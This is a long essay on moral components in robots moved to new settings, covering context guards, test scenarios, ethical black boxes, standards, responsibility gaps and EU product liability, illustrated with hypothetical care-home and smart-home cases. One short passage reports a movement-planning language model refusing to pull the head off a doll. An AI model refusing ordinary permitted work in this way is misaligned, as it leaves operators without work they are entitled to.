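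A proof like this covers far more cases than a trial could, but B(fire) refers only to what the program believes. JUNO treats any statement it hasn't received as false. If the smoke detector has a flat battery, JUNO believes there is no fire, and the theorem still holds even if the house is burning. D(evacuate) means only that JUNO tries to evacuate, and the attempt may fail if the front door is stuck. Dennis and colleagues assume that some other system supplies the right statements.

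The checker also combines only contexts that somebody wrote down. A robot with guards for a factory and a hospital would fall back on its default values in a hotel, and nothing would signal that it was somewhere new. A designer could add a guard that is true whenever all the others are false, with the rule "stop and call somebody". This guard would cover unlisted places, but it wouldn't help if the robot mistook the hotel for a hospital.

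### The house that would not evacuate

Rules can also fail in a context that their developers foresaw. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a third version of the smart home, based on the principle of double effect. This principle, from Catholic theology, can allow harm as a side effect of doing good, but never as a means to it. The developers assigned 10 points for people's safety and −1 for having the lights on, because that uses electricity. They expected that in a fire after dark, the house would turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, scoring 9 in total.

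The house did not evacuate the people inside. They needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a means to their safety. The lights also had a negative score, so the program classified them as a harm used as a means and ruled out the plan.

Each line of that model looks reasonable, and residents would probably have approved it. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that an ethical program can be wrong even after the people affected have approved it. The developers couldn't agree at first on how to fix the model, but they now lean towards treating electricity use as a further result of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect.

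Dennis and Fisher also recommend testing specific scenarios that have a known right answer. In one of their scenarios, an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing should choose a public road only if no empty field is available. They suggest a robot that learns its users' values could rerun standard scenarios after each change and report any surprising result. A hospital could do the same whenever a robot arrives from elsewhere or the maker updates the robot's language model.

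### Writing down the intended setting

Guards and test scenarios both depend on a description of the setting. For driverless cars, this description is called the operational design domain, and it states the conditions in which the maker intends the car to work. It typically covers the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. The car can check most of these with sensors or a map, and if it leaves its domain, it should hand over control or come to a safe stop.

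Even for cars, the list of road conditions can omit something important, such as whether enough remote workers are available to answer the cars. Waymo ran short of these workers during the San Francisco blackout.

A domain for a moral component would also have to cover people and norms. For the patient who takes the care robot home to a shared flat, the robot's rules suggest a list like this:

| Part of the context | Assumed at the centre | To check at the flat |
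|---|---|---|
| Task | Exercise sessions and approved snacks | Will the patient also ask for alcohol? |
| People | Nurses who know each diagnosis | Flatmates and visitors who don't |
| Place | A room at 26 degrees is too warm | Is the flat more humid? |
| Customs | Closing the door protects privacy | What does a closed door mean in this household? |
| Law | Listed staff may see medical data | Who may see it now? |
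| Body | The robot can close the doors | Can it close these ones? |
| Priorities | A diabetic patient's diet comes before a wish for food | Should it still, in the patient's own home? |
| Help | A nurse is on duty | Who answers at three in the morning? |

A sensor could check the humidity, but a person has to answer most of the other questions.

No published scheme seems to cover all of this. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) comes fairly close, with four questions about a human-shaped robot: whether it suits the place and task, whether people can understand its actions, whether it fits social norms, and whether its behaviour is accountable and acceptable. These would make good headings for describing a domain, but an operator would still need specific entries under each to compare with the new site. *EgoNormia* (2025) sorts norms about behaviour in shared spaces by their purpose, mainly to help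 decide which matters more when two conflict. An IEEE study group has proposed classifying humanoids partly by their contact with people, from none to physical collaboration, according to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. This classification would show that a warehouse robot needs a fresh assessment before it lifts patients, but it would not help decide whether the robot should wake a patient to lift them.

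### Checking the new site

The designer has to start the list, because only the designer knows why the limit is 26 degrees. The operator then has to compare it with the new site, because the maker may never have seen that site. The list's immediate use is to show which rules need changing, though it may later affect who is liable for an accident.

The people affected should then review how the robot ranks values. In 2019 Winfield and colleagues recommended that users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives scrutinise a robot's ethical rules, or the cases from which it learned them. *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, recommends involving the intended users in designing the robot, because social rules differ between cultures. Dennis and colleagues also ask who is left out of such consultations. Emily Ackerman was not a customer of the delivery robot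 that blocked her kerb ramp, but a wheelchair user on a review panel might well have foreseen the problem.

A panel should see what the robot would do in particular cases, such as a fire at night or a patient who refuses a pill, as well as read the rules. If it reads only the rules, it could make the same mistake as the smart home's developers.

Winfield and colleagues propose that the next step be a probationary period in which people, perhaps the same panel, review every ethical decision the robot makes. After that, the reviewers would investigate only accidents and near misses.

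An operator can use simple arithmetic to estimate how long probation might need to be. A robot that errs in 1 per cent of its decisions has about a 5 per cent chance of making 300 in a row without a mistake, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. So 300 correct decisions in a row are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. At ten decisions a day, that takes a month, and a robot with an error rate just under 1 per cent would still make a mistake about every ten days. The calculation assumes that later decisions resemble those in the trial. A fire probably won't break out during that month, so the operator has to stage one. IEEE (2025), the engineering body, has approved a project on how to design and report studies involving people and robots, which could make trials at different sites easier to compare.

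### Recording what the robot decided

An ethical black box, the robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, can help investigators find out why something went wrong after the trial. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for one. The recorder can store what the robot sensed, what its motors did and what it decided, with the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording does not affect the robot's behaviour.

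The draft standard requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. The operator's name, the robot's version number, and any record of decisions and the reasons for them are optional. A recorder could therefore meet the standard without showing why a robot disclosed a diagnosis. Charisi and colleagues had called data on the internal state of a robot's ethical governor crucial because it would let investigators discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

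The draft has no dedicated field for the context the robot identified, but a maker could use one of the free fields to record which guard formulas were true. For a robot that has moved, this may be the most useful entry, since it would show whether a rule was bad or the robot had applied a good rule in the wrong context.

When the memory is full, each new record replaces the oldest. A robot that writes one record a second and has room for 86,400 keeps one day of records. That is enough to investigate a collision, but not to find out how a flatmate learned of a patient's diabetes a month ago. Keeping records for longer could mean storing more pictures and sound from someone's home, and Charisi and colleagues list privacy among the problems that need research.

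### What the standards cover

BS 8611 is the British guide to ethical risks from robots. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (BSI, 2023), is intended for operators as well as designers. It covers physical, psychological and social hazards over the robot's whole life. It offers guidance, so a robot cannot pass or fail it.

In 2021, the IEEE approved two standards that had been drafts in 2019. IEEE 7000 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. IEEE 7001 covers transparency, including whether people can find out why a system acted as it did.

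Standards for humanoids are less advanced. Prather and Keller (2025) explain in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for the IEEE study group, that most existing robot standards are written for machines that don't have to keep their balance. The report is a plan for writing standards and is not binding. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most focused on physical safety, with less on standards or on social and ethical questions.

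In June 2026 IEEE approved a project to write a *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)* (2026) for homes, schools and care settings. The recommended practice will cover risks such as people becoming too attached to a robot or leaving moral decisions to it. None of these documents appears to set a test that a robot's moral component must pass again after the robot moves to a new setting.

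### When stopping does harm

No review will foresee everything, so a robot also needs a fallback. The usual fallback is to stop or ask a person for help, which Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark rewards. But stopping can be dangerous. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and warn that if a humanoid fails completely, it may collapse and trap a toddler or an elderly person.

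Refusing to act can also leave somebody in danger. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) imagine a woman who has had a few drinks at home and tries to escape a violent partner by car. The car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. The device is an ordinary safety feature with no moral reasoning, and its rule is a good one in almost any other situation.

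Stopping is a safe fallback only if nobody comes to harm while the robot waits. A designer can check this for each task in advance. A robot can stop halfway through folding towels, but if it is lifting a patient, it should lower them back onto the bed first. The operator also has to make sure somebody will answer requests for help, including when several robots send them at once.

### Should robots make moral judgements at all?

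Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would avoid much of this work by leaving moral reasoning out of robots, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Engineers already deal with dangerous machines by adding safety features, such as guards on lawnmowers, or by limiting where people use them, such as keeping chainsaws out of daycare centres. A machine can also work in a morally charged place without having a moral role. The AI system Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves the decision to the person taking the call.

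Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but argue that safety is not enough when doing nothing would let someone come to harm, when a robot must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. A robot designed only for safety might insist that patients take their medicine even if they have chosen not to. They add that a robot needs its own judgement only where handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

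That condition weakens their medicine example, because there is usually time to phone a nurse about a refused pill. Their argument is stronger for a car that is about to crash and cannot wait for an answer, though such dilemmas are probably rare.

Robbins has since proposed "envelopment", keeping an AI system within known boundaries, as a dishwasher confines washing to a box. For driverless cars, this would require zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people outside these zones would be left with more dangerous human drivers, and that an animal could still get in. Envelopment is even harder for a care robot, because it can't exclude the patient, who is unpredictable.

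*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight authors, who often disagree. Fabio Fossa imagines a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. A robot that keeps feeding her without injuring her is safe, but arguably wrongs her. He concedes that designers could make robots freeze whenever a moral question comes up, but thinks the robots would then be much less appealing.

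Adam Poulsen takes a middle position: robots should have moral freedom only in situations chosen beforehand, and safety should always come first. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the controls but takes them back if the user is about to hit something. Alan Winfield had doubts about ethical robots but thought a moratorium was premature because nobody had begun to develop them commercially.

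Poulsen's proposal fits well with a written domain, since both require somebody to list the situations in advance. But putting safety first does not ensure that a robot's programming will work in a new setting, as the factory arm that was useless on the ward was following a safety rule. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's proposal has the same difficulty, because somebody has to understand a new setting before they can tell which robots are safe there.

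Language models have also made moral reasoning harder to leave out. In 2018 a maker could simply not write a moral component. Today a maker who chooses a model only to plan a robot's movements may find that it refuses to pull the head off a doll. The maker would then have to either find a model that doesn't make moral judgements or test this one's judgement at each new site.

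## Who is morally responsible when a transferred ethical program fails?

Testing at every new site will still miss some failures, and the people who get hurt will want to know who is to blame. Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame if the robot keeps learning as it works.

Suppose a company designs a robot to watch over a hospital ward at night. When a patient gets out of bed, the robot can leave them alone or call a nurse, and its moral component weighs the patient's freedom against the risk of a fall. Nurses press one button if a call was useful and another if it wasn't. Of the robot's first 100 calls, 30 were useful. To spare the nurses pointless alarms, the robot stops calling if the share of useful calls drops below 5 per cent.

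A care home then buys the robot. One resident has walked the corridor three times a night for years, and the staff mark every call about him as not useful. The robot doesn't record who is walking. After 167 nights it has made 501 more calls. Only 30 of its 601 calls have been useful, so it stops calling about anyone. A few weeks later a woman with a fever gets up confused, falls on the stairs and lies there until morning. Neither the company nor the care home foresaw this failure, which was unlikely on the ward because patients went home after a few days and no single person's habits could dominate the count.

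### The argument that nobody is to blame

The case for a responsibility gap, a harm for which a machine's conduct seems to leave no person fairly to blame, runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A machine that learns at work follows rules that its surroundings have partly shaped, and nobody can fully predict them.
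3. So for some of the machine's actions, neither its maker nor its operator has enough knowledge and control to be to blame.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine itself.
5. So for some harms, there is nobody to blame.

The first three steps come from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary products. An operating manual describes how a device will behave, and so transfers control of it from the maker to the operator. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

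A learning machine fits neither case. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a child. Neither its owners nor its maker told it to gallop. He adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn, so its designer can't simply remove them.

The fourth step comes from *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007), which describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thinks that unless the programmers were negligent, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but didn't choose that target. The machine remains, but blaming it would require being able to punish it, and in Sparrow's view only something that can suffer can be punished. It would have to suffer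 in such a way that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent, and no existing machine comes close to that.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because we owe it even to our enemies that somebody can answer for their deaths. He doesn't extend this conclusion to the weapons that existed when he wrote, which he compares to long-range artillery, where an officer who decides to fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The night robot is much closer to artillery than to a weapon with its own reasons for bombing people.

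The argument also doesn't apply to every moral component. Matthias accepts that if a program stores its knowledge as explicit rules, people can inspect and correct them at any time. The rehabilitation centre's 26-degree limit is such a rule, so on his account a failure in a damp climate would leave no responsibility gap. A robot constitution is a harder case, because anyone can read the rules but nobody can tell from the model's weights how it will apply them. Still, if the weights stay fixed, a designer can test the model again before each move, whereas the night robot changed after its last test.

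### How much does somebody have to foresee?

Everyday blame usually requires only that a person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Someone who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though they couldn't have known which child would run into the road. Nobody could have predicted that this woman would fall on that night, but the company built the robot to call less often when staff dismissed its calls, and the care home knew that confused residents sometimes get up in the dark.

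Matthias partly accepts this. In his example, a lift learns the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He doesn't think the manufacturer is responsible for that delay, but says it might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the most important one for a robot moved to a new setting, because the buyer depends on the warning to know what to check.

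He also thinks statistics don't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against an error. An error rate doesn't predict the next error, but it does help a buyer decide whether to use a machine and how closely to watch it, and people can be to blame for those decisions.

Nyholm (2017) makes a similar point with a simpler example in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. If you choose to use dangerous equipment that runs on random numbers, you are responsible for the harm it does, even though nobody could have predicted it. Unpredictability therefore doesn't create a responsibility gap unless the machine is also an agent acting independently of the people around it. Nyholm thinks that current automated cars and military robots are not such agents.

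Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, thinks that any responsibility gap would result from human choices. People would have to build and accept a machine that nobody understands or controls, and then also accept that nobody answers for what it does. They could accept such a machine and still hold someone responsible for it. This is close to Winfield's view that responsibility always lies with humans, though Johnson treats human responsibility as an arrangement that people could abandon.

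After an accident, Johnson would ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions explained how to use the machine, and whether the users followed them. In the care home, the parts worked and the staff pressed the buttons as instructed. But the instructions left out the fact that the staff's answers about one man would change how the robot treated everyone else. That was a fault in the instructions, and arguably in the design too, so the company seems to deserve most of the blame.

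Johnson shows that people can avoid a responsibility gap, but they may not have done so in a particular case. One engineer chose the 5 per cent threshold, another left out the residents' identities to protect their privacy, a salesperson recommended the robot to care homes, and a manager signed the order. All four contributed to the fall, but if each decision was reasonable given what that person knew, perhaps none of them deserves much blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which predates robots.

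### Who was in charge?

Nyholm thinks we should look at how people and machines work together. In his example, an adult gets a child to help rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary, so the adult is responsible. People who use robots are usually in the adult's position, and the difficult task is to decide which of them is most responsible. He suggests some questions for cars and military robots, which also apply to the night robot:

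| Question | Answer at the care home |
|---|---|
| Who supervises the robot? | The night staff, who notice only the calls it makes |
| Who can stop it? | The night staff |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The staff's, within limits set by the company |
| Who can best observe its behaviour? | The home sees the residents, and the company could ask for the records |
| Who understands roughly how it works? | The company |

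The staff could have switched the robot off but didn't know there was a reason to, while the company would have understood the problem but wasn't monitoring it. Nyholm would also consider who owns the machine and what role each person has, but leaves open how to weigh these factors.

Companies have given different answers about who is responsible when their cars crash. After one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted "some responsibility". Three months later, a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their technology.

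Nyholm's account works best where people can actually supervise the robot. A night worker can't notice a call that the robot didn't make, so calling that worker the supervisor doesn't show that they could have prevented the failure. Nyholm concedes that a genuine gap in responsibility could open if people lost control of a robot altogether. The night robot example suggests that a smaller gap could open if people kept the off switch but couldn't tell when to use it.

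### Four gaps and an abundance

The woman's daughter may want several things from the care home besides somebody to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps that people often treat as one.

Matthias described the gap in culpability. A gap in moral accountability exists when people can't explain to each other what happened and why, as when the night worker can't tell the daughter why the robot stayed silent. A recorder that stored each change in the robot's calling rate would help, even if nobody was at fault. If a local council ran the home and the company kept its software secret, there could also be a gap in public accountability, because citizens could get no explanation from a public body. The council could prevent that by writing a right to information into the contract.

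The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises before anything goes wrong, when engineers, managers or users don't realise that preventing a certain harm is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. Perhaps nobody at the company thought it was their job to ask what the robot would learn outside a hospital. This gap may be the most useful of the four to consider for robots that move to new settings, because an employer can close it by giving somebody that job.

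Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a new liability law or better explanations from the software would close all four gaps. They want designers to plan the whole system of people and machines for "meaningful human control", so that the system fits the reasons and abilities of the people involved.

Some gaps in blame may be acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's point that a bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, which we accept if the builders took every reasonable precaution. Danaher (2022) goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that we should welcome some gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that not every gap needs closing, but object that the bridge comparison assumes we already know what counts as reasonable care with AI. Their objection is particularly strong for a robot moved to a new setting,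 because there appears to be no standard for retesting it.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there is too much responsibility rather than too little. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through bad luck and no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and the parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. On Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fulfilled that duty. The company and the care home would both meet these conditions, and several of their employees might too.

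This is a good account of what the daughter can reasonably demand. But being answerable for a harm is different from being to blame for it, so Kiener's argument doesn't close the gap in culpability. He acknowledges that an abundance of answerable people creates a practical problem. If twenty people owe the daughter an explanation, each may wait for another to give it.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, would extend some of our ordinary practices of holding others responsible to the machine itself. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he argues that these practices are flexible enough to include new kinds of technology. Johnson focuses on the choices people make when they design a machine, and Tigard on how and where they direct their responses afterwards. The staff could treat the robot's silence as a failure and correct it until it called properly again. That would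 protect the other residents, but a corrected robot can't give the daughter a sincere apology, and it would be strange if the company could offer the correction instead.

### Is the move itself the blameworthy act?

The care home couldn't foresee the fall, but it chose to use a hospital robot outside a hospital. If that choice was careless, somebody is to blame even though the particular failure came as a surprise. Sparrow accepts a version of this, saying that if a manufacturer has made a weapon's limitation clear, responsibility passes to those who use it anyway.

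Suppose the box was labelled "tested only on hospital wards with short stays". A manager who read this, made no checks and left the robot in charge at night would bear much of the blame, but one who tried the robot alongside a human night watch for a month and found no problem would bear much less. The trial would not have revealed the fault, since the robot went on calling for more than five months. Every robot has to work somewhere for the first time, so using one in an untested context can't always be wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on whether the operator had a good enough reason and took precautions that matched the risk.

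The untested part of the context must also have caused the harm. If the robot had missed the fall because of a cracked camera lens, it would have missed it on the ward too, and the move would be irrelevant.

If the company never stated the context, more of the blame falls on it. On Matthias's account, a manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. If the manual doesn't cover long stays, it gives the home no control over what happens during them. But the home is still partly to blame, because anyone who runs a care home knows that its residents stay longer than hospital patients and could have asked whether this mattered. The company is even more to blame if its salesperson said the robot was "suitable for all care settings".

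Two care homes might make the same careless decision, and a resident might fall in only one of them. If the managers are to blame for the decision rather than the fall, they are equally to blame. Nyholm describes a similar argument about self-driving cars by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who would hold users responsible as a group, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because all users create the same risk and only some are unlucky. Nyholm worries that this wouldn't satisfy people who want somebody punished.

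### The nearest human

People who want to punish somebody for a failure can end up blaming whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. This was ordinary driving software with no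 moral component, but it failed because its designers had made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board nevertheless gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

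Vasquez was partly to blame, since her only job at that moment was to watch the road. The crumple zone argument is that she bore too large a share of the blame. People are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them to step in, and the board criticised Uber for doing too little about this. Uber chose the software, the braking and the staffing, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

The night worker in the care home answered truthfully each of the several hundred times they pressed "not useful", yet they are the obvious person to hold responsible. Sparrow noticed the same danger in armies, where holding the commanding officer responsible guarantees that there is somebody to punish, but may punish them for something they couldn't control.

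### Does choosing a setting transfer responsibility?

A company could try to avoid all this by giving the operator a dial. The night robot's dial might run from "safety first", where it calls about everybody, to "freedom first", where it rarely calls. If the home turned the dial and a resident then fell, the company could say the home had made the choice.

Philosophers have mostly discussed such dials for cars. In Jason Millar's "tunnel problem" (2014), a car is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls into the road. It can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar argues that a designer who settles this in advance is like a doctor who makes an end-of-life decision without asking the patient. In an online poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, 44 per cent thought the passenger should decide, 33 per cent chose lawmakers and 12 per cent manufacturers.

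In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) turn this into a design for a knob that ranges from altruistic (favouring other people) through impartial to egoistic (favouring the passengers). Whoever sets the knob takes on much of the responsibility a human driver would have had, and the manufacturer is responsible for whether the car carries out the choice.

Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars*, object that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. Suppose three people are each equally likely to be the passenger in a car that must kill either its passenger or the other two, who are in the road. Each person's chance of dying in such a crash is two in three if every car protects its passenger, but one in three if every car minimises deaths. Whatever the others do, each person is safer with their own car set to protect them, so if people choose freely, the worse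 result is likely. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the law to require a setting that minimises harm.

Their argument is less relevant to the night robot, because the care home is choosing on behalf of its residents, not between its own life and other people's. The residents bear the risk and may disagree with each other, so Millar's comparison with the doctor applies to the home as much as to the company. If a resident wants to walk at night and understands the danger, her choice is a better reason to leave her alone than the manager's.

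An operator who chooses a setting plausibly takes on responsibility for what that setting was supposed to do. If the home chose "freedom first" and a resident fell during a walk she wanted to take, the home should answer for the fall. But no description of "freedom first" would include ignoring a woman with a fever because another resident likes to walk. The company remains responsible for a setting that doesn't work as labeled, including in places where the company never tried it. An operator who keeps the factory setting has chosen even less, particularly if nobody explained the options.

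### Whom people blame

Experiments can show who is likely to be blamed, though not who deserves it. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, asked people to judge a repairman or a repair robot in a mine. A runaway train was about to kill four miners, and the repairman or robot could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. People expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more if it did nothing. In a 2016 follow-up, Malle and his colleagues found this difference when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot but not when it showed a humanlike one, so a new body can evidently change how people judge the same decision.

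People in these studies were willing to blame a robot, although Sparrow thinks blaming one makes no sense. But they had no company or operator to blame instead, so the results don't show that they would excuse the humans.

Awad and colleagues (2020) studied shared control in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared a car and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Elish's idea would predict this pattern, and in the Tempe crash, too, both the human and the machine made mistakes. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might let companies off too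 lightly for faulty software.

A more recent study, *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), provides contrary evidence. De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with about 5,000 people on accidents in which the self-driving car was not at fault. Participants still held its maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The self-driving car attracted more of their attention, so they thought more about what it could have done differently.

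The difference may depend on whether a human made an obvious mistake. If the night worker in the care home had been asleep, people would probably focus on that and pay less attention to the 5 per cent threshold. If the worker had been awake and busy with another resident, they might blame the company even for a fall that no robot could have prevented.

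## Who is legally liable today, the maker or the operator?

The woman who fell while the night robot stayed silent may need years of care, and a court can order someone to pay for it without deciding who deserves the blame. The company sold the robot for hospital wards, but the care home bought it, and one man's harmless walks led the robot to stop calling the staff about anyone. In the European Union, the United States, Britain and China, she could sue the company, the home or both. She would usually have to show that the robot was defective to win against the company, and that the home was careless to win against the home. The legal systems differ in how hard defect and carelessness are to prove, and in whether the home's carelessness reduces what the company owes her.

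No court appears to have ruled on a case in which a robot's moral component failed in a new setting. A judge would have to apply general rules that courts developed mostly in cases about ordinary machines.

### What counts as defective in Europe

The EU's product liability law dates from 1985, and its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), takes effect on 9 December 2026. Under the new law, the maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures, even if the maker wasn't careless. Software counts as a product, even if the robot only reaches it over the internet, so the maker can't avoid liability by arguing that only the program failed.

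The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. If a hospital bought the night robot in November 2026 and sold it to the care home a year later, the 1985 rules would normally still apply. The new rules originally said "after 9 December", which left out a day, until the EU corrected the wording in May.

Each member state also has to write the Directive into its own law. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and that five countries showed no visible progress (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's blog post for small software businesses (*Neue Produkthaftung*,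 2026). If a country misses the deadline, the woman generally couldn't invoke the Directive directly against a private company there, but judges would have to read existing law in line with it where they could.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the Directive favour the woman. The night robot's main purpose was to prevent harm, like a smoke alarm's, and a court must take into account that it failed to do so. The court must also consider how the robot's ability to learn affected its safety. In the preamble, the European Union's legislators conclude that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias thought that makers could have too little control over such machines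 to be to blame, but they may still have to pay for the harm.

The company's best defence is that it sold the robot for hospitals, but courts consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use. Foreseeable use includes any use that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour. It can even include misuse, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration or by children's behaviour around a machine. Care homes also look after frail people at night, so a company that sells a night robot to hospitals should expect care homes to want one. The company would have a much stronger defence if somebody had used the robot to watch over a swimming pool, because that use is harder to foresee.

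A label such as "tested only on hospital wards with short stays" would help the company a little, because courts take a product's labelling and instructions into account. But the preamble states that a warning alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If the company could easily have stopped the robot from going silent, the label probably wouldn't protect the company from liability. If its brochure called the robot "suitable for all care settings", the public could reasonably expect more from the robot.

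### Defects that appear after the sale

Under the 1985 rules, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The company might argue this, since the robot called the staff correctly on its first night in the home. The woman could reply that the defect was in the design from the start, because it let one resident's habits stop the robot from calling staff for everyone.

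She wouldn't need that reply under the new rules. A maker can't use the defence if the defect comes from software within its control, and the software is within its control for as long as the maker can send updates. Most makers of connected robots will be able to do that for years. They can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, but may not be liable on this ground if the care home never installs an update that the company supplied.

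The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company's own engineers knew. This would be difficult to argue here, because anyone who applied the rule "stop calling if fewer than 5 per cent of calls are useful" to a resident who walks three times a night could have worked out that the robot would eventually stop calling. Countries may also withhold this defence in some cases, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

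If the robot's maker built in a defective language model as a component, the woman can claim the full amount from either the robot's maker or the model's supplier. Model developers who release free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, so if the company downloaded such a model, the company alone would be liable for it. A robot that relies on an online model also needs a safe way to behave when the connection drops, because the lack of one can be a defect.

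### Can a care home become the maker?

Someone who alters a robot enough can take on its maker's legal position. Three European laws provide for this, each with its own test and starting date:

| Law | Starts to apply | When a user takes on the maker's role |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed from 9 December 2026 | The user substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control and then puts it back into use |
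| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The user makes an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a hazard or raises a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The user puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk |

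Under the Directive, a modification is substantial if product safety law says it is. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must make the hazards different or worse. If a technician at the home rewrote the calling rule without the company's consent, the home could become liable as a maker. The home would have a defence if it could prove that the harm came from a part of the robot the technician hadn't changed.

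Moving an unaltered robot to a new building is different, because the wording seems to require both a new purpose and a modification. The home gave the robot a new purpose but did not modify it. The same probably goes for turning a dial that the company supplied, since the company must have foreseen that somebody would turn it. The robot did change by learning to stay silent, and under the preamble, continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification. But if that learning remained within the company's control, the company would still be liable for it.

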